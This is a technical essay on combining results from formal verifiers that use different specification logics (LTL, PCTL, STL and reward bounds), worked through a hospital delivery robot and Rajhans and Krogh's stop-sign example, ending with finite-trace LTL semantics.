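# Combining results from different verifiers when stakeholders use different specification logics

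## What the parties ask for and what a verifier's yes means

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system meets a precise statement of what it should do. An engineer builds a model of the system, writes the requirement as a formula in some logic, and runs a tool that checks the formula against the model. Engineers have used the method for decades on communication protocols, hardware and safety-critical control, and now also use it on robots and systems with learned components.

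Stakeholders in the same system may write their requirements in different logics. Each logic has its own tools, so the answers concern different models and have different meanings. A theorem called the conjunction rule gives conditions under which these answers combine into one guarantee about the whole system, but applying it requires knowing exactly what each answer covers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-part approach to checking AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification, called a requirement below, defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the requirement, relative to the world model, and returns a quantitative guarantee such as a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Formally, a policy is the AI system's decision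 rule, which maps everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A requirement assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted set.

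This is still a research programme for the most capable general-purpose models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such techniques cannot yet give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The situation is different for machines with a narrow job, such as the robots and vehicles in most of this field's worked examples.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected requirements to come in a mixture of languages. In their example, a self-driving car has a "rulebook" of prioritised rules, and each rule may use whatever formalism suits it, such as a cost function, a temporal-logic formula, a bound on a probability or an automaton. The languages differ partly because they grew out of different problems. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the probabilistic logics from 1980s work on randomised algorithms,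 through questions about the reliability of computer networks, to costs such as power consumption. People who needed to monitor continuous signals developed their own logic. A party to a verification project tends to bring the language of its profession.

One could try to translate every specification into a single form, usually a reward, which is a number that the AI system learns to maximise. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes how to turn a warehouse robot's requirement to "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions" into a reward. He also notes that learning from traditional temporal-logic objectives is intractable in general. Dalrymple and colleagues add that reward functions typically cannot express some properties that probabilistic temporal logics can. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme is funding a common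 modelling language instead.

This discussion covers only parties whose aims are compatible. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, treats the weighing of stakeholders' preferences as a research question separate from the theory of models and proofs, a sensible separation. In the example that follows, the four parties differ only in how they write their specifications.

### A delivery robot and four requirements

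A hospital robot carries medicines between wards under one fixed policy. No trip lasts longer than 600 seconds. If the robot bumps into someone or something, it logs a collision and continues the trip. Some doors on the way are unreliable. Each attempt to open one succeeds with probability 0.9, and the robot tries again after a failure.

| Party | Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | G ¬(isolation ∧ red), in LTL | At every moment, the robot is not in the isolation room while the light is red. |
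| Insurer | P≤0.01 [F≤600 collision], in PCTL | The probability of a collision within 600 steps of one second is at most 0.01. |
| Engineer | G[0,600] (speed ≤ 1.5), in STL | At every instant from 0 to 600 s, the speed is at most 1.5 m/s. |
| Manager | R≤300 [F ended], with a reward of 1 per second | The expected time until the trip has ended is at most 300 s. |

The setting is plausible. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a project that ran mobile robots for long periods in offices and care homes, with a probabilistic verifier inside the control software. That software could trade off several objectives, but it used one kind of model and one family of tools, whereas the four parties here have hired four different teams.

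### The nurses' rule: every run

A run is one complete behaviour of the system over time, which one can write as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each state carries labels, such as "isolation" or "red", that are true or false there. Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a few operators about the rest of the run:

- X φ holds at a state if φ holds at the next state.
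- F φ holds if φ holds now or at some later state.
- G φ holds if φ holds now and at every later state.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every state before that.

In the standard definition of LTL, runs are infinite, so modellers usually give a finished trip a last state that repeats forever. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every run from its initial state does. The answer is "no" if even one run breaks the formula, however unlikely that run is.

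The nurses' formula forbids the robot to be in the room under a red light, not just to enter under one. A robot that goes in on green and is still inside when the light turns red has broken the rule. A policy that keeps the robot out of the room altogether complies whatever the light does. A policy that sends the robot in can comply only if the light leaves it time to get out, which depends on the world model. If the nurses only meant "do not go in on red", they have written the wrong formula, and no verifier will detect the mistake. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) distinguishes verification, which is about whether one built the system right, from validation, which is about whether one built the right system. A verifier's verdict settles only the first question. Suppose the nurses do mean the strict rule.

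A model checker is a tool that automatically checks formulas against models. It checks this formula by listing the states the system can reach, starting from the initial state and repeatedly adding every state reachable in one step from those already listed, until there are no new ones. If no state on the list has both labels, the rule holds on all runs. If one does, the tool prints the path to it, which is a concrete run that breaks the rule. SPIN, NuSMV and nuXmv are long-established model checkers.

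When the list of states grows too long, the tool can search only the first k steps, which takes less computation. It writes "some run reaches a bad state within k steps" as one large logical formula and passes it to a solver. Any solution is a real counterexample. If there is no solution, no run reaches a bad state within k steps, but without further argument this result doesn't cover later steps. If a step lasts one second, a search to depth 100 leaves the last 500 seconds of a 600-second trip unexamined.

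### The insurer's bound: Markov models and PCTL

The insurer wants a number, so the model needs probabilities. The simplest probabilistic model is a discrete-time Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, labels on the states, and, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. According to the PRISM manual, this is the model to use when behaviour is purely probabilistic and proceeds in discrete steps.

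We can model a hospital door as a Markov chain with two states, "shut" and "open". Each try opens a shut door with probability 0.9 and leaves it shut with probability 0.1. The chance that the door is still shut after three tries is 0.1³, or 0.001.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a bound on the probability of a set of runs. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) gives a compact grammar with two sorts of formula. Path formulas describe runs and take the forms X φ, φ U ψ, and φ U≤k ψ, which means that ψ comes true within k steps and φ holds until then. State formulas describe single states and are built from labels, "not", "and", and P≤p [ψ], which holds at a state if the probability that a run starting there satisfies the path formula ψ is at most p. The bound can also be ≥, < or >. The insurer's F≤600 collision abbreviates "true U≤600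 collision".

An LTL formula is true or false of a run, while a PCTL formula is true or false of a state. PCTL also requires the probability operator P directly around every temporal operator, and LTL has no such operator.

A tool checks the insurer's formula by working backwards. Let x₀ be 1 in every collision state and 0 elsewhere. For k ≥ 1, xₖ is 1 in collision states, and in any other state it is the average of xₖ₋₁ over the successor states, weighted by the transition probabilities. The value of x₆₀₀ at the initial state is the probability of a collision within 600 steps, which the formula bounds. Because the recursion ignores everything after the first collision, a trip with five collisions counts the same as a trip with one. The formula therefore limits the chance of having any collision, but not the number of collisions.

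If the chance of a bump is the same number p in every second, the 0.01 limit allows roughly one bump in 17 hours of driving. A full-length trip then has a collision with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰, which stays below 0.01 only if p is below about 0.0000168.

A Markov chain needs a probability for every transition, but often none is available, for example for what visitors in the corridor will do. A Markov decision process leaves such matters open. Each state has a set of available actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. In planning, these are the AI system's actions, and its policy π determines how they are chosen. Fixing π leaves a Markov chain in which the probability of going from s to s′ is the sum, over all actions a, of π(s)(a) · P(s, a, s′). The environment can have choices too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way, with a set of possible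 behaviours and a verifier that must check every one. An environment strategy settles those choices, and P≤0.01 then holds only if the bound holds under every environment strategy.

Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.00001 per second in a quiet corridor and 0.00002 in a busy one, and the model does not specify which applies. Over 600 seconds, the probability of a collision lies between 0.0060 and 0.0119. The insurer's formula fails, although a quiet corridor would satisfy it comfortably.

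Tools can also compute a probability instead of checking it against a bound. In *PRISM*'s property language, P=? [F success] returns the probability of reaching a state labelled "success", and Pmin=? and Pmax=? return the minimum and maximum probabilities over all ways of making the model's choices. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) uses such queries to plan work that robots share with people, and *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to text generated by language models.

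### The manager's average: reward bounds

For the manager's request, we attach numbers called rewards to the model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) allows one reward for each step the system spends in a state and another for each transition it takes. Rewards can also represent costs. If every second under way has a reward of 1, the total over a trip is its duration, and R≤300 [F ended] holds if the expected duration is at most 300 seconds.

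The expected total from a state is the reward there plus the weighted average of the expected totals from its successors. This gives one equation per state to solve. For the number of tries at a door, the equation is E = 1 + 0.1 · E, so E = 10/9, or about 1.11 tries.

The choice of "ended" as the target matters because, by the usual convention, a run that never reaches the target has an infinite total, which makes the expectation infinite if such runs have any positive probability. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* has an example in which a request can fail permanently, so the expected reward before success is infinite. If the manager had written R≤300 [F delivered], a one-in-a-million chance of non-delivery would violate the requirement even if every other trip took a minute.

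An expectation also guarantees nothing about an individual trip. If 60% of trips take 100 seconds and 40% reach the 600-second limit, the average is exactly 300 and the manager's formula holds. A ward that waits ten minutes for 40% of its deliveries may not consider that much of a guarantee.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues, who wrote PRISM, list three mature general-purpose tools for PCTL and rewards: PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset. All three are still in use. Delgrange, for instance, proposes that language models write world models in PRISM's modelling language for Storm to check. PRISM's download page lists version 4.11 as current, with full support for total rewards and new support for discounted ones.

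Support for rewards has been less consistent than support for probabilities. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a symbolic engine that could return formulas for the probability of reaching a state but could not handle cumulative rewards. The researchers instead multiplied that probability by a fixed cost, which gives the expected cost only if every run that reaches the state incurs that fixed cost and all other runs incur none. Someone who saw only the final figure could mistake it for an answer to the kind of question the manager asks.

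### The engineer's limit: signals in real time

The engineer cares about a physical quantity that varies continuously, and does not need steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses comparisons such as "speed ≤ 1.5" instead of labels, and attaches a real-time interval to each temporal operator. G[a,b] φ holds at time t if φ holds at every instant from t + a to t + b. F[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at some instant in that interval. The until operator also takes an interval. The engineer's formula, evaluated at the start of the trip, covers every instant of the 600 seconds.

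Evaluating an STL formula can also give a margin, which engineers call robustness, instead of true or false. For the engineer's formula, the margin is the smallest value of 1.5 minus the speed during the trip. A trip with a top speed of 1.42 m/s has a margin of 0.08, and one with a top speed of 1.6 m/s has a margin of −0.1. The formula holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative.

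The tools differ in what they cover, which is easy to miss because the formula stays the same. A monitor such as RTAMT evaluates the formula on a recorded signal, so a "yes" applies only to that recording. Breach and S-TaLiRo search for inputs that make the margin as small as possible. A negative margin is a violation, but if they find none, they have covered only the trips they tried. To cover all trips, the engineer needs a tool like CORA, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state that a physical model can reach. If no state in that set has a speed above 1.5 m/s, the limit holds on all runs of the model.

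### Kinds of verdict

A verdict consists of an answer and what that answer covers. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failing inputs are at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. The scale helps readers judge how far to trust an answer, but it does not distinguish what the answer is about. For example, a proof that no run breaks the nurses' rule and a sound bound of 0.009 on the probability of the insurer's collisions are both at level 9.

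Their formal definition has a similar effect, and all four requirements fit it. The insurer's number is the collision probability, with 0 to 0.01 permitted. The nurses' number is 1 if every run obeys the rule and 0 otherwise, with only 1 permitted, and the engineer's works the same way. The manager's number is the expected time divided by the limit of 600 seconds, with 0 to 0.5 permitted. All four numbers then lie between 0 and 1, but the manager's 0.5 is a fraction of the time limit, not a probability, so adding it to the insurer's 0.01 would give a meaningless result.

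Numerical verdicts also carry error. The insurer's recursion stops after 600 rounds, so its only error comes from rounding. For properties without a step limit, many tools repeat the calculation until the values barely change between rounds, which does not prove that they are close to the true value. Sounder methods maintain a lower and an upper bound and stop when the two are close. Either way, the error can matter, since a result of 0.0099 with an error of up to 0.0002 does not settle whether the probability is at most 0.01.

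Statistical model checking simulates many runs and counts outcomes instead of calculating the probability. If the true probability of a collision were above 0.01, then 299 simulated trips without one would have a probability below 5%, so 299 clean trips support the insurer's bound with 95% confidence. Estimating the probability to within 0.001 at the same confidence takes far more trips, about 1.84 million by the standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality). Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that the method works particularly well on Markov chains and over finite time horizons. Where the environment has open choices, the simulator has to pick a strategy for making them, and the estimate applies only to that strategy.

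All of these are still claims about a model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a requirement that a verifier has proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000 and 600 steps, that lower bound is 0.994. The possible reduction of 0.006 is more than half of what the insurer will tolerate in total, and it applies to the nurses' proof as much as to any of the estimates.

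The table below lists expectations in a separate row because of what they leave out. A tool can compute an expectation numerically or estimate it by simulation, and the limits of the method used also apply to the result.

| Verdict | What a yes covers | What it leaves open | On the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all runs | Every run of the model, however unlikely | Whether the model fits the hospital | No reachable state has the robot in the isolation room under a red light |
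| Bounded search | Every run, up to step k | Everything after step k | The nurses' rule holds for the first 100 seconds |
| Numerical value with error | A probability, within a known margin | Cases where the threshold falls inside the margin; which runs fail | The collision probability is 0.0090, give or take 0.0001 |
| Statistical estimate with confidence | A probability, subject to a stated risk that the sample misleads | Other environment strategies; failures too rare for the sample | 299 clean trips: at most 0.01, with 95% confidence |
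| Expectation | The average over all runs | How far single runs stray from the average | The mean trip takes 300 s, and 40% of trips may still take 600 s |

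## When separate verdicts add up to one guarantee

The nurses' verifier checks sequences of labelled states, while the engineer's checks curves of speed against time. Drawing a single conclusion about the robot requires connecting the sequences with the curves, then showing that the two proofs together are strong enough to support it. *Heterogeneous Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Behavior Relations* (Rajhans and Krogh, 2012) gives conditions under which this succeeds for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Engineers of such systems routinely build separate models for the physics, the decision logic and the communication network. Rajhans and Krogh called the usual ways of combining the results "ad hoc at best".

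### Relating runs of different kinds

⟦M⟧ is the set of runs that a model M allows, and ⟦S⟧ is the set of runs that satisfy a requirement S. M satisfies S if ⟦M⟧ ⊆ ⟦S⟧, that is, if S permits every run of M. The comparison only makes sense if both sets contain the same kind of run.

The final guarantee is about the reference model M₀, which models the whole system. Let B₀ be the set of all possible runs of the kind M₀ has. A specialist's model M₁ has runs of another kind, from a set B₁. A behaviour relation R is the set of pairs (b₀, b₁), with b₀ in B₀ and b₁ in B₁, where b₁ counts as a description of b₀. For the delivery robot, a reference run might record the robot's position and speed and the state of the light throughout a trip. One relation pairs that run with its speed curve, and another pairs it with the sequence of labels that the nurses' model uses.

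If X is a set of runs from B₁, then R⁻¹(X) is the set of runs from B₀ that R pairs with at least one run in X. This operation carries a statement about the specialist's runs back to the reference runs, and two definitions use it:

- *Heterogeneous abstraction.* M₁ is an abstraction of M₀ through R if ⟦M₀⟧ ⊆ R⁻¹(⟦M₁⟧). In words, R pairs every run of the reference model with at least one run of M₁.
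- *Heterogeneous implication.* S₁ implies S₀ through R if R⁻¹(⟦S₁⟧) ⊆ ⟦S₀⟧. In words, if R pairs a reference run with a run that satisfies S₁, the reference run satisfies S₀.

Adding pairs to R makes the abstraction condition easier to satisfy and the implication condition harder. If R pairs everything with everything, any M₁ that has a run is an abstraction of M₀, but S₁ implies only trivial specifications because R⁻¹(⟦S₁⟧) is the whole of B₀. If R is empty, S₁ implies every S₀, but M₁ is no longer an abstraction. A useful R accounts for every reference run and is still restrictive enough for S₁ to constrain those runs. Both conditions must also use the same R, because proving abstraction with one relation and implication with another does not establish the guarantee.

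### The conjunction rule

Suppose now that n specialists have models M₁, …, Mₙ, requirements S₁, …, Sₙ and relations R₁, …, Rₙ, each of which links B₀ to that specialist's runs. No single requirement has to imply the system-level requirement S₀. They only have to do so jointly:

⋂ᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹(⟦Sᵢ⟧) ⊆ ⟦S₀⟧

The left side is the set of reference runs that pass every specialist's requirement at once. The conjunction rule has three premises: each Mᵢ is an abstraction of M₀ through Rᵢ, each Mᵢ satisfies its Sᵢ, and the Sᵢ jointly imply S₀. If all three hold, M₀ satisfies S₀. The proof follows a single run:

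1. Take any run b of M₀.
2. Each Mᵢ is an abstraction of M₀, so Rᵢ pairs b with some run bᵢ of Mᵢ.
3. Mᵢ satisfies Sᵢ, so bᵢ satisfies Sᵢ.
4. Rᵢ therefore pairs b with a run that satisfies Sᵢ, which means that b lies in Rᵢ⁻¹(⟦Sᵢ⟧). This is true for every i, so b lies in the intersection.
5. The requirements jointly imply S₀, so b satisfies S₀. Since b could have been any run of M₀, all of them satisfy S₀.

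In symbols, ⟦M₀⟧ ⊆ ⋂ᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹(⟦Mᵢ⟧) ⊆ ⋂ᵢ Rᵢ⁻¹(⟦Sᵢ⟧) ⊆ ⟦S₀⟧. The argument does not depend on which language each Sᵢ is written in or which tool checked it.

The rule works only for positive verdicts. An abstraction may have runs that correspond to no run of M₀. If a verifier finds that M₂ violates S₂, the run that violates it may be one of these, so the specialist has to check whether the real system could produce it.

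Rajhans and Krogh also give a rule, disjunctive analysis, for models that each cover only some of the runs. An engineer splits the runs of M₀ into groups, and each model has to cover its own group. Each requirement then has to imply S₀ by itself, because the verdict on model 1 doesn't cover runs in group 2. The engineer can also nest the two rules, splitting a problem by cases and then splitting one of the cases by aspect.

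### Two cars at a stop sign

Their example comes from a driver-assistance system for junctions where a minor road meets a major one. A car waits at the stop sign while another approaches on the major road at 20 to 30 m/s. The waiting car may, but need not, set off before the approaching car reaches an imaginary marker 300 m from the junction. If it hasn't set off by then, it must stay where it is. It can go straight across or turn right, and it can't change that choice once it has started. The system-level requirement is that the waiting car is never inside the conflict zone when the approaching car reaches the junction.

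Rajhans and Krogh split the problem by cases, with one model for going straight and one for turning right. They then verify the straight crossing with three smaller models.

| Model | Requirement | How they established it |
|---|---|---|
| The approaching car's position | It takes at least 9 s from the marker to the junction | Arithmetic: 300 m at 30 m/s takes 10 s |
| The crossing car's motion inside the 4.5 m conflict zone | It is clear within 8 s of starting | Newton's laws: from rest at 0.25 m/s², √(2 × 4.5 / 0.25) = 6 s |
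| A discrete model of the decision logic, with no distances or times | If the other car is close and this one hasn't started, it never starts | LTSA, a model checker for systems described by events |

The first behaviour relation pairs a run of the whole crossing with the approaching car's position curve. The second pairs the run with the stretch of motion inside the conflict zone, and the third pairs it with the sequence of discrete states it passes through.

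The two hand calculations and the model checker's result together imply that the cars don't meet. If the waiting car starts before the other car reaches the marker, it is clear within 8 s of starting, and the other car takes at least 9 s to arrive from the marker. If the waiting car hasn't started by the time the other car reaches the marker, it never starts. None of the three results could support this safety claim alone, because the discrete model has no clock and the two physical models have no decision logic.

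Rajhans and Krogh treat the right turn less satisfactorily, writing only that it can be handled in a similar manner. Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues (2014) repeat the example with more of the numbers in *Supporting Heterogeneity in Cyber-Physical Systems Architectures*. The turning car accelerates at 2 m/s² or more and has to cover 170 m before it counts as clear. At the lowest acceleration that takes √170, or about 13 s, while the approaching car may need only 10 s from the marker. With those figures the right-turn model violates its requirement, and the marker would have to be about 391 m out. The straight crossing is unaffected, but the claim about the whole junction needs both cases.

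### What goes wrong without each premise

Without abstraction, a correct proof may not apply to the system that is actually running. Suppose the reference model allows a car to stall halfway across. The crossing model excludes this because its cars always accelerate at 0.25 m/s² or more. The 8-second verdict is still true of the crossing model, and the three requirements still jointly imply safety, but the stalled car is in the junction when the other one arrives.

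If one verdict is missing, the others are not enough for the guarantee. Suppose a fault in the decision logic lets the waiting car start when the other is 100 m away. The approaching car still takes at least 9 s from the marker, and the waiting car still clears within 8 s of starting. But from 100 m away, the approaching car can arrive in as little as 3.3 s.

The joint implication fails in a different way. Suppose the team that models the crossing proves only that it takes at most 12 s, perhaps because 12 s was the figure in its contract. All three verdicts are true and all three models are abstractions, but together they permit a run in which the crossing takes 11 s and the other car arrives after 9 s, so the safety claim doesn't follow. This failure doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The crossing really takes at most 6 s, so no collision is possible, and the remedy is to prove a tighter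 bound for the same car.

### When correct verdicts disagree about a number

The discrete model distinguishes only "far", "close" and "in the intersection", so its verdict is true wherever the marker stands. Suppose the installers put the marker 150 m from the junction, while the team that models the approaching car assumes 300 m. Every verdict is correct about its own model, but a car at 30 m/s covers 150 m in 5 s, and the crossing can take 6 s.

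If somebody wrote out the behaviour relations in full, including the marker's position, the joint implication would fail and reveal the mistake. In practice, different people build the models, and each writes down only a number. The second half of the 2012 paper therefore treats such numbers as explicit parameters, which are real-valued constants that affect behaviour, such as a speed limit or the width of a lane. Each model and each requirement has its own copy of the parameters it uses, with a constraint on their values. An auxiliary constraint, C_aux, ties the copies together, for example by stating that the marker distance is the same in two models.

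To compare constraints on different parameters, the paper uses projection. The projection of a constraint onto a set of parameters keeps the values of those parameters for which some choice of all the others satisfies the constraint. The consistency condition has one part for models and one for requirements:

- Take the system-level ranges together with C_aux and project them onto a model's parameters. The range that the model covers must contain the result.
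- The values for which a specialist verified a requirement must lie within the projection of the system-level requirement's constraint and C_aux.

Roughly, models may be too permissive and requirements too strict, but not the reverse. In the stop-sign example, the system-level speed range is 20 to 30 m/s, and the approaching-car model covers 18 to 32 m/s. The system-level minimum acceleration is 0.25 m/s², and the crossing model goes down to 0.2 m/s². The requirements still hold over these wider ranges, since a car at 32 m/s takes 9.4 s to travel 300 m and the slowest crossing takes 6.7 s.

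C_aux must also not narrow the system-level ranges. If it excluded speeds above 25 m/s, the verifiers would prove safety only up to that speed, even though the guarantee covers faster traffic, and everything would still look consistent.

C_aux contains the timing constraint √(2h/a) ≤ t_y < t_x ≤ d/v, where h is the width of the conflict zone, a the lowest acceleration, d the marker distance and v the highest speed, and t_y and t_x are the time limits in the two physical requirements. Such limits exist only if d is greater than v√(2h/a), which equals 180 m for these numbers. The 300 m marker meets this condition, but the 150 m marker doesn't. Rajhans and Krogh point out that a designer can use the constraint to find the acceleration a car needs, or to place the marker when driver data give the acceleration.

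The formal treatment of this example has a gap. The definition of joint implication with parameters projects C_aux onto each requirement's parameters separately, which loses the inequality t_y < t_x because it links two requirements. For the approaching car, the paper's printed projection is "true", so t_x can take any value. Read literally, the premise then fails, because a requirement with an arbitrarily small t_x permits a car that arrives at once. A check of the combination therefore must not split a constraint that links two parties' parameters. Fixing the limits at 9 s and 8 s repairs the argument, because the ordinary conjunction rule then applies directly to the widened models.

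*Using Parameters in Architectural Views to Support Heterogeneous Design and Verification* (Rajhans, Bhave and colleagues, 2011) applies an earlier version of the parameter method to one car following another. The researchers proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera that the follower never hits the leader if the total delay in its control loop stays below a bound ε. They designed the controller in Simulink, an engineering simulation tool, and obtained the communication delay from a network simulator. The auxiliary constraint ε = T_s + T_c links the three models, where T_s is the controller's sampling period and T_c is the communication delay. Only the KeYmaera model has a safety requirement, while the other two supply parameter values. The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the simulated communication delay.

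The same can happen to the hospital's four parties. The insurer's team may calculate its collision probability for a robot that moves at 1 m/s, while the engineer proves that the speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s. Both results are correct, but neither covers collisions at 1.4 m/s. If the constraints are formulas about real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison, an algorithm can always decide whether they are consistent. It can't check that each team wrote down all the parameters that matter.

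### Where the rule stops

The conjunction rule compares sets of runs, and a probability is not a property of any one run. Two robots could be able to make exactly the same trips, even if one collides on one trip in a thousand and the other on every second trip. Their sets of runs are identical, so the rule can't distinguish between them and can't establish the insurer's requirement. It can't establish the manager's average for the same reason. The nurses' and engineer's requirements do fit the rule, because each run either satisfies them or doesn't. Carrying a probability from one model to another requires a stronger kind of abstraction that preserves probabilities.

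Rajhans and Krogh let designers choose how to establish that a model satisfies its requirement, and they mention semi-formal methods such as systematic exploration of states. But the proof uses the full inclusion ⟦Mᵢ⟧ ⊆ ⟦Sᵢ⟧, which neither a search that stops at step 100 nor 299 clean simulated trips establish. If one verdict rests on such evidence, the combined claim is unproven, even when the other verdicts are proofs.

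The abstraction premise is the hardest to establish. The definitions state what a behaviour relation must achieve, but someone has to construct each relation for the problem at hand and argue that it is right. The 2012 paper's argument that the three small models are abstractions is a single sentence, which states that none of them is more restrictive than the model of the crossing. That is plausible, but it overlooks runs in which the car stays at the sign. The crossing model describes only the part of a run inside the conflict zone, which is empty in those runs, so the premise holds only if an empty stretch counts as a run of the crossing model.

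For larger systems there may be no reference model to compare with. In a diagram of the full stop-sign system, with models for sensing errors, communication delay, computing time and drivers' reactions, Rajhans (2017), in *Model-Based Design Challenges for Cyber-Physical Systems*, labels the model at the top "cannot be created in practice". Rajhans and colleagues had already accepted this in 2011, when they wrote that engineering judgment determines whether a set of models is acceptable as abstractions of the real system. The theorem then arguably has a premise that nobody can prove. In the 2011 paper, they attribute the method's value to the discipline of writing down how models, parameters and constraints relate. That seems right to me as far as it goes, because a written relation gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. But a guarantee that rests on judgment here is weaker than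 the word "theorem" suggests.

### Building an abstraction from parts

The 2014 paper makes the abstraction premise easier to establish for systems of interacting components. It examines when separate abstractions of the components combine into an abstraction of the combined system. Abstracting the components separately would let the team responsible for one car work without the other car's model.

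Combining two components means keeping only the runs that both allow, and an arbitrary behaviour relation is not enough for this. Suppose a relation pairs a reference run with two abstract runs, p and q, where one component's abstract model allows only p and the other's allows only q. Each abstraction works separately, but the combined abstract model allows neither run, so it doesn't cover the reference run. Rajhans and colleagues prevent this by requiring functions, which assign exactly one abstract run to each reference run, and by requiring the functions of different components to agree on shared variables. The conjunction rule doesn't need functions, because it maps each requirement back to the reference runs before intersecting the results.

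They apply this to the discrete model of the stop sign. The two cars share the approaching car's position and the event of passing the marker. Approaching cars start between 400 and 420 m away, so with the marker at 300 m, every one of them passes the marker and then reaches the junction, as in the discrete model. With the marker at 410 m, some cars start between it and the junction and never pass it. The discrete model has no such run, so it is no longer an abstraction, and LTSA's verdict does not cover those cars.

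The paper also connects the models to a diagram of the system's components and connections, which the AcmeStudio tool can compare with the structure of each model. This guards against combining verdicts about systems that are built differently. However, the parameters were still constants, so the constraints could not describe a quantity that changes during a run. The relations also linked whole runs, which made them awkward to construct, so the researchers suggested looking for relations between individual states instead.

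One of them, Ivan Ruchkin, later took another route with Sunshine and colleagues in *IPL*. They call the direct relation of model behaviours theoretically elegant but object that it offers limited automation and makes the models depend on each other. Their example is a mobile robot whose energy use is modelled both by equations fitted to data from past trips and by a planner that runs in PRISM. The planner merges turns into forward movements to save computing time, while the equations treat turns separately, so the estimates can diverge. If the planner's estimates are too low, the robot may run out of power. Their Integration Property Language lets an engineer specify a bound on the disagreement for every sequence of driving straight, turning and driving straight again. Ordinary logic handles the fixed facts, such as the map and the list of movements, and the planner's own model checker answers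 the LTL or PCTL questions. Each model stays in its own tool. This covers the changing quantities that the 2014 constraints could not, but it establishes only that two models agree, and a safety claim still needs a further argument.

The general problem is still open. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025) describes rigorously combining verification results across languages as a continuing challenge. It proposes combining the program logics themselves, the rules for proving facts about programs in each language, so that a single proof can cover a system with parts in several languages.

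## Mismatches about time and the length of a run

A behaviour relation has to specify how the runs of two models line up in time. Teams that write the same formula can overlook this, because two tools that accept it can still differ on whether a run ever ends, what happens between two states, and how many seconds separate those states.

### Runs that end and runs that go on forever

Standard LTL describes infinite runs, but a log of a robot's day is finite. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine what LTL formulas mean on finite runs. The syntax stays the same, but F φ means that φ holds at some step up to and including the last one, and G φ means that φ holds at every such step.

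Suppose the hospital's maintenance team wants the robot to keep returning to its charging dock, and writes G F docked, "always eventually docked". On an infinite run, this holds if the robot returns to the dock infinitely often. The formula F G docked, "eventually always docked", holds if the robot at some point docks and never leaves. A robot that forever alternates between trips and charging satisfies G F docked but violates F G docked.

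On a run whose last step is n, both formulas mean only that the robot is docked at step n:

- If G F docked holds, then F docked holds at step n. No step comes after n, so the robot is docked at n. Conversely, if it is docked at n, then from every step there is still a docked step to come, namely n.
- If F G docked holds, the robot is docked from some step through to n. Conversely, if it is docked at n, then G docked holds at n, so F G docked holds from the start.

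Checking the formula on a log of one shift can therefore give a misleading result. The formula fails for a robot that charges after every trip if the log ends while the robot is in a corridor, and it holds for a robot that works all day without charging and rolls onto the dock in the last second. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that putting an implication between G and F restores a useful meaning. For example, G(low battery → F docked) holds on a finite run if the robot reaches the dock after every low-battery warning, before the log ends.

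Some requirements are satisfiable only on infinite runs. *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, gives a formula that can be read as a rule for a courier. The courier must visit the pharmacy at least once, go to the ward at some point after every pharmacy visit and to the pharmacy at some point after every ward visit, and never be in both places at once. A courier that shuttles forever complies, but no finite run can, because the last visit has no follow-up. Earlier researchers reused automata (machines that read a run state by state) built for infinite runs to check finite ones, accepting any run that ended in an accepting state. For the courier's rule, that method accepts runs that break the rule.

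The meaning of the operator X, "next", is unclear at the last step, where there is no next state. A *strong next* is false there, and a *weak next* is true. For example, the rule G(command → X open) requires a door to be open one step after the robot sends the command to open it. If the log ends on a command, the rule fails with a strong next and holds with a weak one. The strong version suits someone who needs evidence that every door opened, while the weak one suits someone looking for faulty doors, since a log that ends on a command doesn't show whether the last door failed to open. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) provides both operators in one library. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum) analyses the usual convention of repeating the last state forever, under which "next open" at the last step means "open now".

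To repair the mismatch, De Giacomo and colleagues turn each finite run into an infinite one with an explicit marker:

1. Add a new label, "end", that becomes true after the last real step and stays true forever.
2. Make every other label false wherever "end" is true.
3. Rewrite the formula so that it ignores the added states. F φ becomes F(φ ∧ ¬end), G φ becomes G(φ ∨ end), a strong next X φ becomes X(φ ∧ ¬end), and a weak next becomes X(φ ∨ end). The until operator needs a similar change.

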